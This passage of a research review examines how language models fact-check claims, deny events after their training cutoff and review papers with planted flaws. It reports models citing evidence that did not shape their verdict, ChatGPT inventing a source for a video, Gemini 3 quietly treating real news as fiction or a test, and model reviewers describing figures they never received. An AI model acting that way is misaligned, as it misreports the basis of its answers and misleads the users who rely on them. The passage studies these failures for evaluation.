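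Qwen 3.5 9B was right about 186 of the 300 claims, or 62 per cent. Always giving the same answer would have scored 35 per cent. The larger Qwen 3.5 27B was right about only 156, mainly because it answered more often that the evidence was insufficient. It gave that answer for 151 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller model, although it was the correct answer for only 45 of the 300. When the larger model gave any other answer, it was right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the smaller one.

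The models had everything the human annotators had recorded, so missing information can't account for most of these errors. Many of the errors concern how much evidence is enough, which is partly a matter of convention. Claims with conflicting evidence were especially hard. The smaller model got 7 of these 45 claims right, compared with 70 per cent of the other 255. The models were fairly small, and the researchers had compressed them and switched off their step-by-step reasoning, so the largest current models would probably do better.

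Pavlíček and colleagues also removed the relevant evidence and left only the unrelated questions and answers. The two Qwen models and two more elaborate procedures built from them then gave a definite verdict on only 7 to 14 per cent of the claims. This is some evidence that models rarely give a confident verdict when the text they have is irrelevant to the claim.

The newest commercial models also make errors when they have the source at hand. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a public leaderboard, run by the company Vectara, that measures how often models add unsupported claims when they summarise a document. In October 2026 the rates for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI ranged from 6.5 to 19.2 per cent. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6 per cent. Summarising is a different task from fact-checking, but both require a model to keep to what the evidence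 supports.

The quality of the evidence also matters. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compared systems on four sets of claims about science, climate and general news. Replacing the evidence the systems retrieved with evidence people had selected raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points. On climate claims from social media, the language models were less accurate with retrieved evidence than with the claim alone. A search can return plenty of text on the right subject that doesn't help settle the claim, and some that misleads.

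### Following the evidence or falling back on memory

If a model has no truth signal, its verdict should follow whatever text it reads, accurate or not. A result in Shah (2026), *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, seems to fit this prediction. Shah took professional fact-checking articles, used a language model to remove every sentence that gave away the verdict, and asked two small models to judge the claims. Llama 3.1 8B correctly rejected the claim in 80 per cent of the English cases. When Shah altered important details in the sentences most relevant to each claim, accuracy fell to 22 per cent with lighter editing and 17 per cent with heavier editing. Deleting relevant sentences reduced accuracy less, to 56 per cent with lighter deletion.

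But the model was prompted to base its verdict on the evidence, and it may have learned nothing about these claims in training. A person given only the doctored articles and the same instructions would also misjudge many of the claims. A test for a truth signal would have to alter the evidence on subjects the model had already learned about.

Shah's results in other languages are harder to explain by a lack of facts. Llama's accuracy was 25 per cent on Greek claims, but translating those claims into English raised it to 64 per cent. Translation adds no facts about the claims, so the model must have failed to use some of the facts it had when the claims were in Greek.

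In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that models often relied on memory rather than the evidence they were given. They asked a model for a verdict and the sentences that justified it, deleted those sentences, and asked again. A model that relied only on the evidence should now answer that it doesn't have enough. But the models often kept their verdict and cited some other sentence, or none. In one example, a model judged that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the researchers deleted the sentence that said so, the model gave the same verdict and cited a sentence that didn't support it.

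Deng and colleagues conclude that current models rely more on what they learned in training than on the evidence they receive. Some of the persistence may be justified, because the remaining sentences can also support a claim, which the researchers acknowledge in designing their own training data. But many of the claims in this test came from Wikipedia, and a model has probably already learned such facts.

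Both experiments tested Llama 3.1 8B. The model changed its verdict when researchers doctored the evidence about an obscure claim, but often kept its verdict when they deleted the evidence for a familiar one. The second result doesn't fit a system that merely repeats its input. Keeping the verdict is still a fault in a fact-checker, because the reader sees a citation that didn't influence the verdict.

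### Chatbots and state propaganda

Most people who check a claim with AI use a chatbot that can search the web. In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, tested six of these chatbots. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* covers 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had shelled.

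All six chatbots pointed out that Ukraine had not. Overall, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the story at the start, analyse the premise or its sources accurately at some point, and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI's answer about a story that Ukrainian soldiers were staying illegally in France did not meet these criteria. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had not published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

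NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, counting only complete failures to challenge the story. The chatbots failed less often, even though a search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links themselves, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the stories most of the time.

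The sources the chatbots found online seem to have affected their accuracy. Claude's unsuccessful answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did. NPR also reports on a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools make more errors where dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Missing information could explain these errors, but a checker that can judge which sources to trust should be misled by dubious ones less often than a checker that goes by the number of sources.

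Earlier results were worse. In a NewsGuard audit that The Decoder reported, six of ten chatbots repeated as fact a fabricated story from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites designed partly to feed falsehoods to AI systems. The assistants also differ in the sources they choose. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) compared four of them on 100 claims and found that Perplexity used the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited more unreliable ones on sensitive topics.

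### Before and after the fact-check

In 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested whether chatbots make fewer errors about a claim once the truth about it has been published. Its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models a neutral question about each claim just before publishing an article on it, then asked again after publication. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after.

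Several models changed their answers once they could read Full Fact's article. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane as real, then corrected themselves. Missing information seems to explain these mistakes, but not some others. Two Gemini models still described a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real after they could read the article, though another Gemini model and Grok used it to correct the same mistake. Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but added the false claim that he wasn't the mayor.

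OpenAI objected that the results didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT because Full Fact had used its API, the interface through which other programs send requests to a model. It also pointed out that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures or videos themselves. Google made a similar complaint about the API and said some of the models were out of date. It said that Gemini consistently debunked the same claims when Google tested them on the Gemini website.

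OpenAI's objection about links is important, because 27 of the 33 errors before publication concerned pictures or videos. A model that can't open a picture can't inspect it, but it can reply that it can't open it. When Full Fact asked about a video of a fire in Glasgow, ChatGPT replied that the video matched footage posted by an Israeli broadcaster on 26 October 2024, and named a street in Tel Aviv. If ChatGPT hadn't seen the video, it had made up a source for it, much as models make up references. The objection is a good reason not to use the trial to measure how often ChatGPT misleads its users, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT would answer without seeing the material.

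### Why the rates are not comparable

The tests behind the 27 per cent in one study and the three-quarters in another are too different for the figures to show that chatbots have improved. In the first, a model without web access had to match one of six grades. In the second, chatbots with web access had to reject stories that were all false.

A fact-checking score can be meaningless if most of the claims in the test have the same verdict, because a program that always gave that verdict would also score well.

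| Test | Possible verdicts | Accuracy of always giving the commonest verdict | A model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeVerna and colleagues, from memory | Six | 31% | GPT-4o: 27% |
| Pavlíček and colleagues, evidence selected by annotators | Four | 35% | Qwen 3.5 9B: 62% |
| Pavlíček and colleagues, earlier test with retrieved evidence | Four | 60% | Qwen 3.5 9B: 39% |
| Shah, English claims with evidence | Four | At least 95% | Llama 3.1 8B: 80% |

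Llama has the highest accuracy in the table, but a program that rejected every claim would have scored much higher on the same test. The same Qwen model appears twice, once well above that program and once well below it. The better evidence probably helped, but the earlier test also had a different mix of claims, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure the effect of the evidence.

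Like a citation test made up entirely of invented references, NPR's test can't show how often the chatbots reject true reports.

Scoring rules can change a result just as much. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI in which 90 per cent of four chatbots' answers about elections failed. An answer failed if it was inaccurate, biased or badly sourced, and only about 36 per cent contained a factual error. The form of the question matters too. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, found that the best chatbots answered over 90 per cent of multiple-choice questions about the day's news correctly, but did 11 to 13 per cent worse when they had to answer in their own words.

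Full Fact's count of 39 can't be turned into a rate without the number of questions its reporters asked, and a single entry may cover up to four models that made the same mistake. NewsGuard's regular audits use few claims, so one unusually easy or difficult claim can shift the results considerably. For example, its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) for May tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims.

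Even the ranking of systems depends on the test. Usmanova and colleagues found that the system that did best on claims from biomedical research, with a macro F1 of 0.70, scored 0.31 on climate claims from social media. The top two systems in a 2025 fact-checking competition also changed places depending on the dataset and the measure. Comparisons within a single study, such as between the same model with and without evidence, are much more reliable than comparisons between studies.

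### Telling a user what the user believes

A fact-checker also has to distinguish whether a claim is true from whether somebody believes it. "The earth is flat" is false, but "Tom believes that the earth is flat" may be true. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of questions called KaBLE to test whether language models can make this distinction. In one task, the user says, "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes, whether or not X is true.

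The journal version of the study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. GPT-4o confirmed 98.2 per cent of true beliefs but only 64.4 per cent of false ones. For DeepSeek R1, the rate fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent.

The models could mostly tell which statements were false. When asked only whether a statement was true, newer models correctly judged 91.5 per cent of the false ones, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2025). They also had no general difficulty with beliefs. When a belief was attributed to someone else, as in "Mary believes that X", newer models did only 1.6 per cent worse on false beliefs than on true ones.

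Other research suggests that models can represent a belief separately from the facts. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) gives open models passages in which a character is wrong about an object's colour. The models then complete sentences such as "Anna thinks the cup is" and "In fact the cup is". If the sentence begins "The cup is", they default to the real colour. The passage states the real colour, so the test measures whether models can follow a story, not what they know about the world.

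KaBLE calls the problem a failure to distinguish belief from fact, which suggests that the models lack a concept. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, argue that the models are answering the wrong question. In one of their examples, the user supposes that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule, and asks whether he or she supposes this. Gemma 3 12B answers no and correctly points out that the pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim, although the question was only about what the user supposes.

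Nguyen and Salim gave ten open models 1,000 of KaBLE's statements, half of them false, with 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate on true statements than on false ones. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", they were 14 points more accurate on false statements. One would expect this reversal if the models were assessing the user's opinion, because it is reasonable to doubt a false statement.

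They then looked at the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. In about 43 per cent of a sample of 9,000 responses, the models checked whether the statement was true. When the statement was false, the models were right only 25.1 per cent of the time if they had checked it, compared with 75.8 per cent if they had not.

To find out whether the fact-checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added one sentence to the prompt. For "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", it had these effects on accuracy when the statement was false:

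| Added instruction | Accuracy on false statements |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3% |
| The model must check facts | 37.2% |
| The model may check facts | 56.8% |
| The model's job is not to check facts | 80.7% |

All three instructions include a reminder that the question is about the user's stated belief, so this reminder alone can't explain the large gain from the last one. But the experiment doesn't rule out that the last instruction merely made the models more agreeable, which would also raise their scores because the correct answer is always yes. Adding questions whose correct answer is no would settle this.

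A second experiment partly addresses this worry. Nguyen and Salim weakened the models' attention to the statement, so that the models drew on it less while generating an answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59 to 71 per cent, while accuracy at identifying the same kind of statement as false fell only from 83 to 80 per cent. If the model had just become more likely to say yes, the second figure would have fallen further. But the other nine models showed little or no improvement, and Nguyen and Salim didn't test the leading commercial models.

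### What the belief error requires

A model with no truth signal should not make this mistake. The answer to "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" is the same whether X is true or false, and the prompt contains everything needed to answer. A model that only continued the text in the most natural way would presumably answer yes in both cases. If a model refuses to answer yes more often when X is false, something inside it must differ between true and false statements and affect its answer.

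Missing information doesn't explain the error either. A model with no information about the First Crusade would have no reason to contradict the user, and would get the question right. A tendency to please the user doesn't explain it, since the model contradicts a user who has just stated what he or she believes. An unused truth signal is the closest of the three explanations, but the name doesn't quite fit, because the model does use its information about what is true when it answers a question about what the user believes.

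Models may reject false statements in KaBLE because the wording is unfamiliar, rather than because they recognise the statements as false. For example, "Buddhist rule" is an unlikely phrase in a sentence about the crusades. A harder version of KaBLE would use popular misconceptions, where the false statement is more familiar than the true one. If models also refused to confirm those beliefs, and readily confirmed true but little-known ones, familiarity could not explain their answers.

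## Why do language models deny events that happened after their training?

Early on 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump announced the operation on social media hours later, as Fortune (2026) reported. The same day, WIRED asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen", and suggested that the user might have been confused by sensational headlines or misinformation on social media. Perplexity also rejected the premise of the question. Claude first replied that it had no knowledge of the event and then searched the web.

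WIRED attributed the errors to the training cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. The Tow Center disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so they concluded that ChatGPT had failed the first time because it hadn't searched. Searches take time and cost money, so chatbot companies use automatic systems to decide which questions need one, and these systems can make mistakes. Perplexity's spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on it.

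The second test is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI may have fixed this problem between the two tests. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that it had apparently done so within hours. He attributes the problem to the models themselves, which he calls "inevitably stuck in the past".

The model's weights held no record of the attack because of the training cutoff, and without a search, ChatGPT did not retrieve any information about it. But neither the cutoff nor the missing search explains why ChatGPT denied the attack, when it could have replied that it had no information about events after September 2024.

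### Not knowing, denying and looking

A model that has no record of an event can answer "I don't know", "it did not happen" or "let me look". The first answer means only that the model lacks information. The second answer is a conclusion from that lack of information and, as with unfamiliar references, it follows only if the model would have a record of the event if it had happened.

Let $E$ be the event and $N$ the absence of any record of it in the training data. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the event happened:

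$$\frac{P(E\mid N)}{P(\text{not }E\mid N)}=\frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not }E)}\times\frac{P(N\mid E)}{P(N\mid\text{not }E)}$$

If American forces had captured Maduro in 2019, much of the training text would mention it. $P(N\mid E)$ would be close to zero, so the absence of a record would be nearly conclusive evidence that they hadn't. But a model with a 2024 cutoff has no record of January 2026, whatever happened then. The last fraction is 1, so the absence of a record is no evidence about whether they captured him that month.

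That leaves the prior odds, which are low for such an unusual event, and the question itself, which is evidence that the event happened. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, and people are 500 times more likely to ask why the United States captured Maduro if it has than if it hasn't. The odds then rise to 1 to 2, or a chance of one in three. This is far too high for a flat denial, and a search would show whether the capture happened.

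A model that denies a recent event is in effect treating the end of its training data as the present. People easily allow for events that happened while they were out of touch. Someone who has just spent six months at an Antarctic base, for example, doesn't tell colleagues that the election they mention never took place.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Google's Gemini 3 denied that the year was 2025. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes an account of this by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had early access to the model that November. Karpathy gave the model articles and pictures from 2025, and it replied that they were fakes. It listed supposed "dead giveaways" that real Wikipedia entries were AI-generated. Karpathy then noticed that the search tool was off. With it on, the model searched the web and accepted the date.

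Karpathy thought this version might have had an outdated system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. But the same article describes similar behaviour when the system prompt gave the correct date. The writer Alice Blair asked Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent AI news. According to the reasoning summary that Google displays, the model treated the newsletter as fiction set in the future. It then returned ordinary editing suggestions without mentioning this.

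The problem also persisted when the model could search. In a February 2026 test described in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, Gemini 3 correctly named Pete Hegseth as the head of the US Department of War, but its reasoning described the search results as something that "screams alternate reality or satire". *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* also reports that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end. The displayed reasoning is therefore a poor guide to how often users get a wrong answer, but it shows that supplying the right information does not always remove the doubt.

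A lack of information can't explain this behaviour. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives the model's cutoff as January 2025. The present can't be earlier than the cutoff, and developers release models months after it, so November 2025 was a plausible date. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user reports a similar error by an earlier model, which attributed dates in 2025 to a fault in the computer's clock. When the user questioned this, the model apologised and said that April 2025 was only about a year away.

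### What in training may encourage denial

Pretraining text describes the world as it was at the time of writing. A model with a 2024 cutoff was trained on many pages that describe Maduro as president and none that report that he has lost power. Nothing in those pages indicates when someone will use the model.

Post-training may add to the problem. Developers have good reason to teach models to reject false premises, such as the invented stories in NPR's propaganda test. But without a search, a model may be unable to tell a false premise from a true one about events after its training, so it may learn to reject both. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may revert to its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for example by stating that crabs have never existed. Reverting is sensible in that case, but it produces errors when the facts have changed since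 training, as when a country has a new president.

Blair suspects that Google trained Gemini 3 on so many artificial tests that it came to treat ordinary requests as tests too. This would fit the references to simulations in its output, but it is speculation. Google could check by training two copies of the same base model, one with those tests and one without, and asking both about recent news.

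### Finding out where a model's information ends

Developers usually publish a cutoff, but it may not match what the model has learned. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured cutoffs with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. It used questions that nobody could have answered reliably before the news came out, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one.

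If the training data end at some date, the scores should drop there. To find such drops, the researchers put the scores in order of date and used an algorithm called PELT, which divides a series into segments. In a common version, it chooses the division that minimises

$$\sum_{\text{segments}}\;\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2+\beta m$$

where $y_i$ is a score, $\bar y$ is the average score in its segment, $m$ is the number of breaks and $\beta$ is a penalty for each break. Suppose the scores are 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0. With no break, the average is 1 and the total is 8. One break in the middle brings the total down to $\beta$, so the algorithm adds it if $\beta$ is less than 8.

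| Model | Cutoff given by developer | Cutoff given by model | Measured drops | Questions declined after last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
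| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 13% |

Some models' scores drop twice. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in early 2023 and to 0.05 at the end of 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its developer may have added only selected text from the period between the two drops. The measured dates are estimates of the earliest likely cutoff, because a model may also score badly by declining questions it could have answered. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model can have information from a few months after its stated cutoff, even if it denies knowing about anything later.

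When asked for their own cutoffs, most of these models gave a date that was too early. A model can't look up its cutoff in its weights, and most of its training text was written before anyone had settled the date. That text does contain a lot of discussion of older chatbots. GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, the cutoff of GPT-3.5, which was the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, so it may have repeated a date that appears often in that text. Training data also contains less text about the months just before the cutoff, because people go on writing about an event for years. A model that estimated its cutoff from the amount of text about each year would therefore guess too early.

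The last column of the table shows that many models can decline questions about events they have no record of. The instructions helped by telling the models not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if necessary. Many questions also included a date, so a model could decline on that basis alone. The test doesn't count denials separately, but Pęzik and colleagues describe one possible case. A model asked when the boxer George Foreman died might reply that he is still alive "as of 2025", although he died in March 2025.

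### Better scores on newer claims

*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) found that models judged claims from after their training cutoff more accurately than earlier ones, the opposite of what we would expect if they were limited only by their information. The study gave five models 61,514 claims in 30 languages that professional fact-checkers had already judged, and asked for "true", "false" or "no verdict". GPT-4o correctly judged 72.57 per cent of claims from before its cutoff and 80.45 per cent of later ones. The gap was larger for GPT-3.5, at 66.05 and 79.75 per cent.

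The difference could come entirely from the mix of true and false claims. Suppose a model correctly rejects 90 per cent of false claims but accepts only 40 per cent of true ones. Its accuracy will be 72.5 per cent if 65 per cent of the claims are false, and 80.5 per cent if 81 per cent are false, although it is no better at judging either kind. The mix may well have changed, since the claims up to 2020 come mostly from an older dataset and the later ones from a different collection. Separate accuracy figures for true and false claims would show whether this explains the result.

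GPT-4o also gave no verdict on 43 per cent of the claims, and the accuracy figures leave these out. A model can therefore score well by answering only the easier questions, without knowing more. The omission matters even more in a follow-up test with claims from August 2024 to February 2025. GPT-4o gave a verdict on only 917 of the 1,970 claims that referred to events after its cutoff. It was right on 766 of them, which is 83.5 per cent of the claims it judged but 39 per cent of the total.

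Saju and colleagues suggest other explanations. A claim made after the cutoff may concern an older event, OpenAI may have trained the model further on newer data, and models may judge claims partly by tone and plausibility. The first two don't account well for the follow-up, which singled out claims about new events, although GPT-4o itself did the sorting. The main study used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. If the follow-up used the same version, later training can't have taught it about events from that August.

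Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for this last idea in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They asked GPT-4o mini to play the part of various American adults and rate how believable 40 true and 240 false claims were, from 1 to 7. The true and false claims were about the same events, all from after the model's cutoff. True claims averaged 4.03 and false ones 3.25. A randomly chosen true claim got a higher rating than a false one about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

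A model can partly separate true from false reports of events it has never read about. Briefing the model on common persuasion tactics, and reminding it that a claim can use them and still be true, widened the gap from 0.77 to 2.06 points. But GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources, so some of the difference may come from how AI-generated text reads.

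Plausibility is a useful guide to ordinary news but a poor one to extraordinary events, such as the capture of a president. Suspicion can also cause errors. When Guo and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the briefing without the reminder, it rated true claims as less believable and did no better at rejecting false ones. In a small way, this result parallels the worry that teaching models to resist misinformation may also teach them to deny real events.

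### When a document contradicts the training data

A search solves the problem only if the model accepts the results. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes three kinds of conflict that can prevent this. A document may contradict what the model learned, two documents may contradict each other, or the model may have learned incompatible claims and answer differently when a question is reworded.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that doctored documents changed models' answers more easily on facts that never change than on facts that change often. Ideally, a new document would change a model's answer more easily about who runs a country than about where somebody was born. If the finding holds for current chatbots, documents are least likely to correct their answers where their training data are most likely to be out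 of date.

The network doesn't seem to have a simple switch between using documents and using memory. *Memory vs. Context?* describes work by Li and colleagues on attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Some heads push the model's answer towards the document and others towards what the model learned in training, but they can swap roles when the conflict between the two changes slightly.

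A model may also give an outdated answer when its weights contain the newer one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested four open models on who holds various positions and selected cases where a model gave the old name but had verifiably stored the new one too. Putting a date at the start of the prompt led the model to give the new name in 61 to 81 per cent of these cases. Intervening in the activations of a single layer changed the answer in 72 to 85 per cent.

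In these errors the model has the information but doesn't use it, whereas in the Maduro case the event was missing from the weights altogether. A date in the prompt may be enough to fix these errors, but only a search will help with missing events. The researchers' attempt to detect unused information automatically did little better than chance on unfamiliar subjects, so a user who gets an outdated answer can't yet tell whether adding a date would be enough or a search is needed.

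## Can a language model review a draft unlike anything in its training data?

A model that reviews new research can't have learned in training whether the results are right, because nobody had published them when its training ended. The same is true of recent news, but a draft gives the model pages of data and argument to check.

A reviewer can check whether a draft is consistent with itself, for example whether the abstract gives the same figure as the table and whether the conclusions follow from the results. Comparing the draft with the literature shows whether the idea is new and whether the cited works support it. Comparing it with the world may mean repeating an experiment. A model may fail at these last two comparisons because it lacks information from outside the draft. But if the text gives a score as 0.907 and the table gives 0.807, the draft contains everything a model needs to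 find the contradiction. Failures to find such contradictions are therefore the most useful for deciding between the explanations.

Checking a draft for contradictions tests its consistency more than its truth. A careful fraudster can invent consistent data, and a reviewer who looks only for contradictions will approve the paper. Researchers study contradictions partly because they can insert them into a draft and so know which errors a reviewer should find.

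### Flaws that left the reviews unchanged

*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) describes a paper's reasoning as a hierarchy. The method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions together support the paper's findings. A finding is sound only if everything beneath it is sound and supports it. A reviewer needs background knowledge to judge the method, but can judge whether the results support the conclusions mainly from the paper itself.

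Dycke and Gurevych had GPT-4o mini break one of these links in papers that leading AI conferences had accepted. For example, it presented correlations as causes or weakened a result that a conclusion relied on. One paper reported a 5 per cent gain in accuracy, and the altered version added a gain of 7 per cent that no experiment had produced. They made 391 flawed versions of 133 papers this way. Another 540 versions had only harmless changes, such as British instead of American spelling.

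If a reviewing system notices the flaws, its reviews of the flawed versions should be harsher. Dycke and Gurevych measured how far each review differed from the review of the original paper in its number of comments about soundness, its share of positive remarks and its overall score. For each measure they calculated

$$z=\frac{|\bar d_{\text{flawed}}-\bar d_{\text{harmless}}|}{\sigma_{\text{harmless}}}$$

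where $\bar d$ is the average change in the review after each kind of edit, and $\sigma_{\text{harmless}}$ is the standard deviation of the changes after harmless edits. They then averaged $z$ over the three measures.

None of the 12 systems that Dycke and Gurevych ranked reacted significantly more to the flaws than to the harmless edits. The highest average $z$ was 0.126. To check that their measures could detect a difference, they also simulated a competent reviewer. They reworded one system's reviews of the original papers and, for the flawed versions, added a comment about the planted flaw and lowered the score. This simulated reviewer had a $z$ of 1.70.

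A comparison of averages can hide individual successes, especially when the reviews are as unstable as these were. Reviews of the same paper before and after a harmless edit shared only 27 to 57 per cent of their points, depending on the system. The flaws weren't all clear-cut either. Three postgraduate researchers judged that 90 per cent of the edits they examined damaged the paper's soundness, but even with the edits highlighted, they agreed with one another only weakly.

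*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) used 115 of the flawed papers to measure how often a review listed the planted flaw as a weakness. The best existing system, running on a model with 397 billion weights, listed it 21 per cent of the time. Two systems trained to imitate human reviews did so 2 and 5 per cent of the time. The paper's own system, also called ProReviewer, did so 27 per cent of the time with a model of 8 billion weights.

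ProReviewer keeps a log of the paper's claims and marks each one as supported, weak, invalid or still to be verified. It uses the log to decide which section to read next, and every criticism in the final review has to cite an entry. If the introduction describes a method as working across many domains but the experiments cover only one, the log should record the gap.

The log also helps explain some of the failures. ProReviewer often overlooked inconsistent numbers or confused the direction of cause and effect. But in some cases it recorded the planted flaw in its log and then left it out of the review. A study of the final reviews alone could not have distinguished these cases from those in which the system failed to find the flaw.

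### Contradictions within a sentence and across pages

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR. The papers were submitted after the training cutoffs of the two open models that reviewed them, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. When asked for an ordinary review, the models found 12.1 per cent of the errors.

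The models did better when one sentence was enough to reveal the mistake. One type of error is a claim that a method "significantly outperforms the baseline" followed by a p-value of 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. From the text alone, Pixtral found 67 per cent of these errors. It found 36 per cent of the numbers that contradicted a figure elsewhere in the paper, and Qwen found 1 per cent. Neither model found any reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy falls with depth in a paper whose tables show it rising. The 145 errors fall into eight subtypes, so the rate for each is rough, but the pattern suggests that the models rarely compared distant passages.

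Half of the reviews that the models wrote from text alone described figures the models had not received. The review form had a field for comments on figures, and the instructions told the models to write "not assessable" if they had none. Some of the descriptions may have come from the paper's captions, but a reader would still assume that the reviewer had looked at the figures. The lack of figures doesn't explain why the models filled in the field anyway, which is much the same problem as inventing a reference to complete a list.

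The models found fewer errors when they had the figures as well as the text than when they had only the text, and Qwen's scores rose by 0.5 to 0.9 points out of ten. This suggests that a lack of information wasn't the main problem. If it had been, the figures should have made the reviews better.

Human reviewers gave average scores of 3.4 to the clearly rejected papers, 5.4 to the borderline ones and 6.8 to the clearly accepted ones. Part of this spread arises because Alharbi used the human scores to form the groups. But the models, working from the text, gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. Alharbi also had Qwen act as editor and accept or reject each paper after reading the reviews. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6 per cent of the time, the same rate as a rule that accepted any paper to which the models gave an average score of at least 6. Since the models' average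 for every group was at least 7.0, that rule must have accepted most of the papers.

### Asking for a review and asking for errors

Alharbi also tried a prompt that told the models to check the abstract against the tables and the text against the figures. The share of errors they detected rose from 12.1 to 22.2 per cent. The prompt contained no new facts about the papers, so the models must have been able to find some of the errors they had missed in their ordinary reviews. They may have been unable to detect the other 78 per cent, or a better prompt might have helped them find more.

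*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier example of this effect. In a 2023 study by Liu and Shah, GPT-4 struggled to find deliberate flaws in 13 papers when asked for a general review, but did better when asked for errors. Referees' reports are selective, and a referee who thinks a paper has nothing new in it may not mention a wrong decimal. So if a review doesn't mention an error, the model may not have looked for it, may have looked and missed it, or may have found it and left it out.

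Xi and colleagues therefore asked models only to find errors. They started from papers accepted at ICML, another machine-learning conference, and had GPT 5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite passages in each paper so that one of its main claims no longer held. The model that had planted the error then searched for it, and the researchers discarded the errors it found. Only 7 per cent of GPT 5's errors and 39 per cent of Gemini's passed all the filters, so the 713 errors in the final test are unusually hard to find.

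Each of five models could return up to ten suspicious passages, with the most serious first.

| Model | Planted error in the first passage | Planted error among up to ten passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 19.8% |

The second column favours models that return more passages. GPT 5 and DeepSeek typically returned nine, and Gemini four. The scores don't reflect whether the other passages contained real errors, so they don't show how much of an editor's time false alarms would waste.

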